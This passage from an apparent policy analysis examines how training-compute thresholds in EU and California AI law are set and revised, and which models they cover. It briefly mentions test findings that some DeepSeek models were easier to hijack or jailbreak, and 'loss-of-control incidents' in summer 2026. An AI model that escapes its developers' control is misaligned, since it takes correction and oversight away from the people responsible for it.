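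| Scenario | Hardware for the largest run in 2030 | Notable models above 10²⁶ by the start of 2027 | By 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | $30 billion | About 10 | 61 |
| Median | $200 billion | About 30 | 235 |
| Aggressive | $1 trillion | About 80 | 528 |

The median forecast looks too high so far. It predicted 10 models above 10²⁶ by 2026, but CSIS reported that Epoch AI was tracking only three in May 2026. GPT-6 Astra brings the number to at least four. For the median to be right in January 2027, about 26 models without a published estimate above 10²⁶ would also have to be over the threshold.

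Some of the models with no compute figure are probably above 10²⁶ FLOP, since many of them are the newest leading models. Epoch AI also based its forecast on models that had compute estimates, so a fall in disclosure would by itself lower the published count. Still, 26 is a lot of models to miss. Anthropic has said that most of its 2026 models used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, and OpenAI seems to have trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5. The true number is more likely to be close to the conservative scenario, though no outsider can confirm it.

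Counts at 10²⁵ are even less certain. In mid-2025, Epoch AI listed 33 models at or above that level. It had compute figures for 25 of them and included the other eight because of their performance and their developers' resources. It could not rule out another 22. CSIS later reported a count of about 18, even though a model's training compute can't decrease, so the total depends heavily on which estimates the counter accepts.

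All these forecasts show the number of models rising. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, published by the research organisation GovAI, projects that between 103 and 306 foundation models will have been trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028. If developers sold all of them in Europe and the Commission's evaluation unit still had 36 people, each person would be responsible for about three to nine systemic-risk models.

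Epoch AI's forecast also leaves out models that a law might count. It treats a model and its later fine-tuned versions as one, so DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 count once, and it includes only publicly known, notable models. Leaving out other models matters little near the frontier, where new models tend to attract attention, but it matters much more once a threshold has fallen far below the frontier. Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models that probably exceeded 10²³ FLOP, the EU's indicator for general-purpose models, but considered only 156 of them notable.

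### Four ways to move the line

Each way of revising a threshold gives something up.

| Method | Speed | Certainty for developers | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| New legislation | Usually a year or more | High once the law passes | Elected lawmakers |
| EU delegated act | Months | Moderate | The Commission, unless Parliament or the Council objects |
| California's yearly recommendations | Yearly advice, then a new law | High | Elected lawmakers, on an agency's advice |
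| Line relative to the largest model | Immediate | Low | Lawmakers choose the formula, and the leading developer's training run sets the number |

**New legislation** has the strongest democratic backing and can change the duties along with the threshold, but it is rarely fast. New York rewrote its law within about three months of the governor's signature, but only because she and the legislature had already agreed on the changes. Lost Coast Outpost's *What Counts as Catastrophic Risk?* (2026) reports that California's lawmakers are reopening SB 53 less than a year after it took effect. Even so, a bill introduced in December 2026 would normally take effect in January 2028. If the long-run trend continues, the largest training runs will have grown almost fivefold by then.

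A delegated act lets the European Commission change details of a law when that law gives it the power to do so. As the Center for Data Innovation notes, Article 51(3) of the AI Act lets the Commission amend the thresholds this way and lists improvements in algorithms and hardware as reasons to do so. Under Article 97, the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, each have three months to object, and either can extend the period by another three. Training compute doubles roughly every six months on the long-run trend, so the procedure is fast enough to keep up if the Commission chooses to start it.

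The Commission does not appear to have proposed changing the threshold, which was still 10²⁵ in late August 2026. News coverage of the AI Office's work since then mentions no draft. The 2025 advice to raise the threshold to 10²⁶ came from outside experts, whose study states that it does not represent the Commission's position.

Those experts suggested reviewing the threshold twice a year, based on how many models it covers, how much more capable recent models have become, and what is known about efficiency. A threshold meant to cover only the leading models would need to allow for about a twofold increase in compute to stay useful for six months. *Training Compute Thresholds* also proposes that regulators publish non-binding ranges for future thresholds, so that developers aren't surprised by a rule change during a training run, which takes two to six months.

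Developers could schedule their training around fixed review dates, or reveal selected results beforehand to influence the outcome. The study therefore leans towards a permanent expert body that can act whenever the evidence changes. It acknowledges that such a body would need more staff and would give developers less warning, and that companies could try to manipulate it by disclosing abilities in models they do not plan to deploy.

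California's Department of Technology conducts a yearly review, and an analysis by the California Assembly describes its role as offering guidance. The department's first report to the legislature is due by 1 January 2027. The official schedule for these reports, State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, has no end date and showed no reports filed as of August 2026. According to a summary from the California Legislature, the vetoed SB 1047 would have had a state agency issue regulations each year to update the definition of a covered model, so the threshold could have moved without a new statute.

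Keeping the decision with elected lawmakers makes the process slow. The department considered only comments it received before 1 June 2026, three months before GPT-6 Astra came out. If its first report leads to a law in 2027, that law would normally take effect in January 2028, 19 months after the comments closed. If the long-run trend continues, that is long enough for the largest training runs to grow tenfold.

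The statute also gives the department conflicting guidance on which way to move the threshold. It calls for a definition that covers models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development", which suggests a threshold that rises with the leading models. But the law's purpose is to manage catastrophic risk, and a model can still pose that risk after a better one appears. One of the five statutory considerations is matching thresholds elsewhere, but this doesn't settle the question because the EU uses 10²⁵ and the federal discussion draft uses 10²⁶.

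### A line relative to the largest model

A relative threshold needs no review. *Training Compute Thresholds* gives the example of a threshold set at one tenth of the largest known training run. GPT-6 Astra's training run is estimated at 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so the threshold would now be 9.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, very close to the American figure.

Secrecy makes this much less practical. If the estimate for GPT-6 Astra could be wrong by a factor of 31 in either direction, the correct threshold could be anywhere from 3.0 × 10²⁴ to 2.9 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Every other developer's legal duties would depend on a number that only OpenAI knows. Even a perfect estimate could be for the wrong model, because another company may have trained a larger one without announcing it.

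A regulator could collect the totals in confidence and announce only the resulting threshold, but anyone could then multiply the threshold by ten to find the largest total. Rounding the threshold to fixed steps such as 10²⁵, 3 × 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ would reveal the largest total only to within a factor of about three. Basing the threshold on an average of the five largest runs would hide more. Neither method would account for runs that the regulator doesn't know about.

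A relative threshold also gives the leading developer some control over its competitors' obligations. For the hypothetical project described earlier, the broadest way of counting gave nearly twice the total of the narrowest. If that project were the largest run in the world, counting broadly would raise the threshold and release smaller models from the class, possibly including the leader's own, while counting narrowly would lower the threshold and bring in more rivals. A regulator that ties everyone's threshold to one developer's declaration has to audit that declaration especially carefully.

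Tying the threshold to the industry's growth trend would remove this influence and let developers calculate the threshold years ahead. But the trend can change. Suppose lawmakers had set the threshold at a tenth of Grok 3's compute in February 2025 and raised it 4.3-fold a year. By September 2026 it would have reached 4.6 × 10²⁶, about half the estimate for GPT-6 Astra. The class would have shrunk to two or three known models, even though no one had decided to narrow it.

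Both kinds of relative threshold also fail to account for improvements in training efficiency. They rise with the largest training runs even if models trained with the same amount of compute become more dangerous each year.

### The dispute over 10²⁵ and 10²⁶

In October 2026, the venture capitalist David Sacks criticized a draft federal bill that he said Anthropic had written, which had a threshold of 10²⁵. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reproduces his post. Sacks said some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable for "true frontier companies", but warned that it "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" and damage start-ups.

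At $2 per chip-hour and 40% utilisation, 10²⁵ operations cost about $14 million. A well-funded start-up can already afford that, and the price falls as chips improve, so more companies will eventually be able to afford it. But "most of Silicon Valley" is an exaggeration, because most start-ups build on other companies' models and never train anything near this size. The 33 models on Epoch AI's mid-2025 list came from 12 developers. Most were very large companies, such as Google, Meta, Nvidia, Huawei and Saudi Aramco, though the list also included Mistral and Inflection.

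Two months later, on 7 December 2026, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1, the ASSURE Act, in California's legislature, the same day as SB 27. It is not law. Mowshowitz, who endorses the bill, reports that it would lower the state's threshold from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵, the level Sacks opposes. Washenko (2026), in *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies*, likewise writes that it would extend the state's rules to more companies.

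AB 1 would also change the obligations that come with being in the class. According to Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026), developers would have to assess frontier models for catastrophic risk before using them internally or releasing them. They would also have to report critical safety incidents within 24 hours, or within one hour if lives were at imminent risk. The strongest requirements, including state-assigned evaluators working inside the company, would apply only to large frontier developers. The bill would define these as developers that spend more than $100 million a year on frontier AI research and development, whereas SB 53 uses revenue.

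That second change may matter as much as the first. The small laboratory in the earlier example, whose best model took 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, is outside SB 53. Under AB 1, it would be a large frontier developer if more than two thirds of its $150 million research budget counted as frontier research. A start-up that spent $14 million on one training run and $40 million a year in total would be a frontier developer with lighter duties. Those duties are still heavier than SB 53's, so Sacks's concern about start-ups still partly applies, but they would avoid AB 1's most expensive requirement.

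Other critics want to keep the class small for different reasons. The Center for Data Innovation calls over-inclusion a "compliance tax" on developers whose models pose no catastrophic risk, and argues that special rules lose focus when they cover hundreds of models. The Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, praises SB 53 for its narrow scope but expects that a fixed threshold of 10²⁶ operations will come to miss efficient new models while still covering inefficient old ones.

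This drift is already visible at the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, is above it at an estimated 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro, released three years later and far more capable, is just below it at an estimated 9.7 × 10²⁴. One fix, mentioned in *Training Compute Thresholds*, is to apply a lower threshold only to models developed after a certain date.

### What each side assumes about risk

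Much of this disagreement comes down to whether danger lies in being the most capable model or in having a particular ability.

People who want a small regulated class tend to assume that the main danger comes from abilities no earlier model had. In their view, once an ability has been around for a while, society has had time to prepare. For example, companies have fixed the software flaws a model can find, and defenders have their own models. If that is right, the threshold should rise with the frontier, and a regulator with few staff should study the 10 or 20 models that show what is coming next.

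Supporters of a lower threshold have reason to assume that a dangerous ability stays dangerous as it gets cheaper to build. It may even become more dangerous, because more developers can then build it and some will be careless. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) gives DeepSeek as an example. Its models were below California's threshold in October 2025, yet tests by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation indicated that they were far easier to hijack or jailbreak than similar models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Even AB 1 might not cover such a developer, since DeepSeek-V4-Pro may be just below AB 1's threshold too.

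Barnett, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, takes this assumption furthest. He discusses an international limit on training compute, which would fail if even one dangerous model could be trained below it, so the limit has to fall whenever training becomes more efficient. He expects compute limits to stop working altogether if a dangerous model can one day be trained on a single consumer chip.

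Bauer-Kahan's case for AB 1 rests more on how companies behave. She points out that much of what the public knows about the loss-of-control incidents of summer 2026 came from the companies' voluntary reports, and that it is unclear whether SB 53 required them to report any of those incidents. This is a good argument for stricter reporting and outside evaluators, but a weaker one for a 10²⁵ threshold, because a legislature could impose both requirements on developers already above 10²⁶.

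The assumption that society adapts is more convincing for some dangers than others. Software companies can use a new model to find and fix their own flaws within weeks, so a threshold for hacking risks could reasonably rise over time. Vaccines and other defences against a new pathogen take much longer, and a model that can help make one remains a threat after better models appear. A single compute threshold can't suit both cases, so a legislature could let its general threshold rise with the frontier and keep a separate, fixed capability test for biological weapons.
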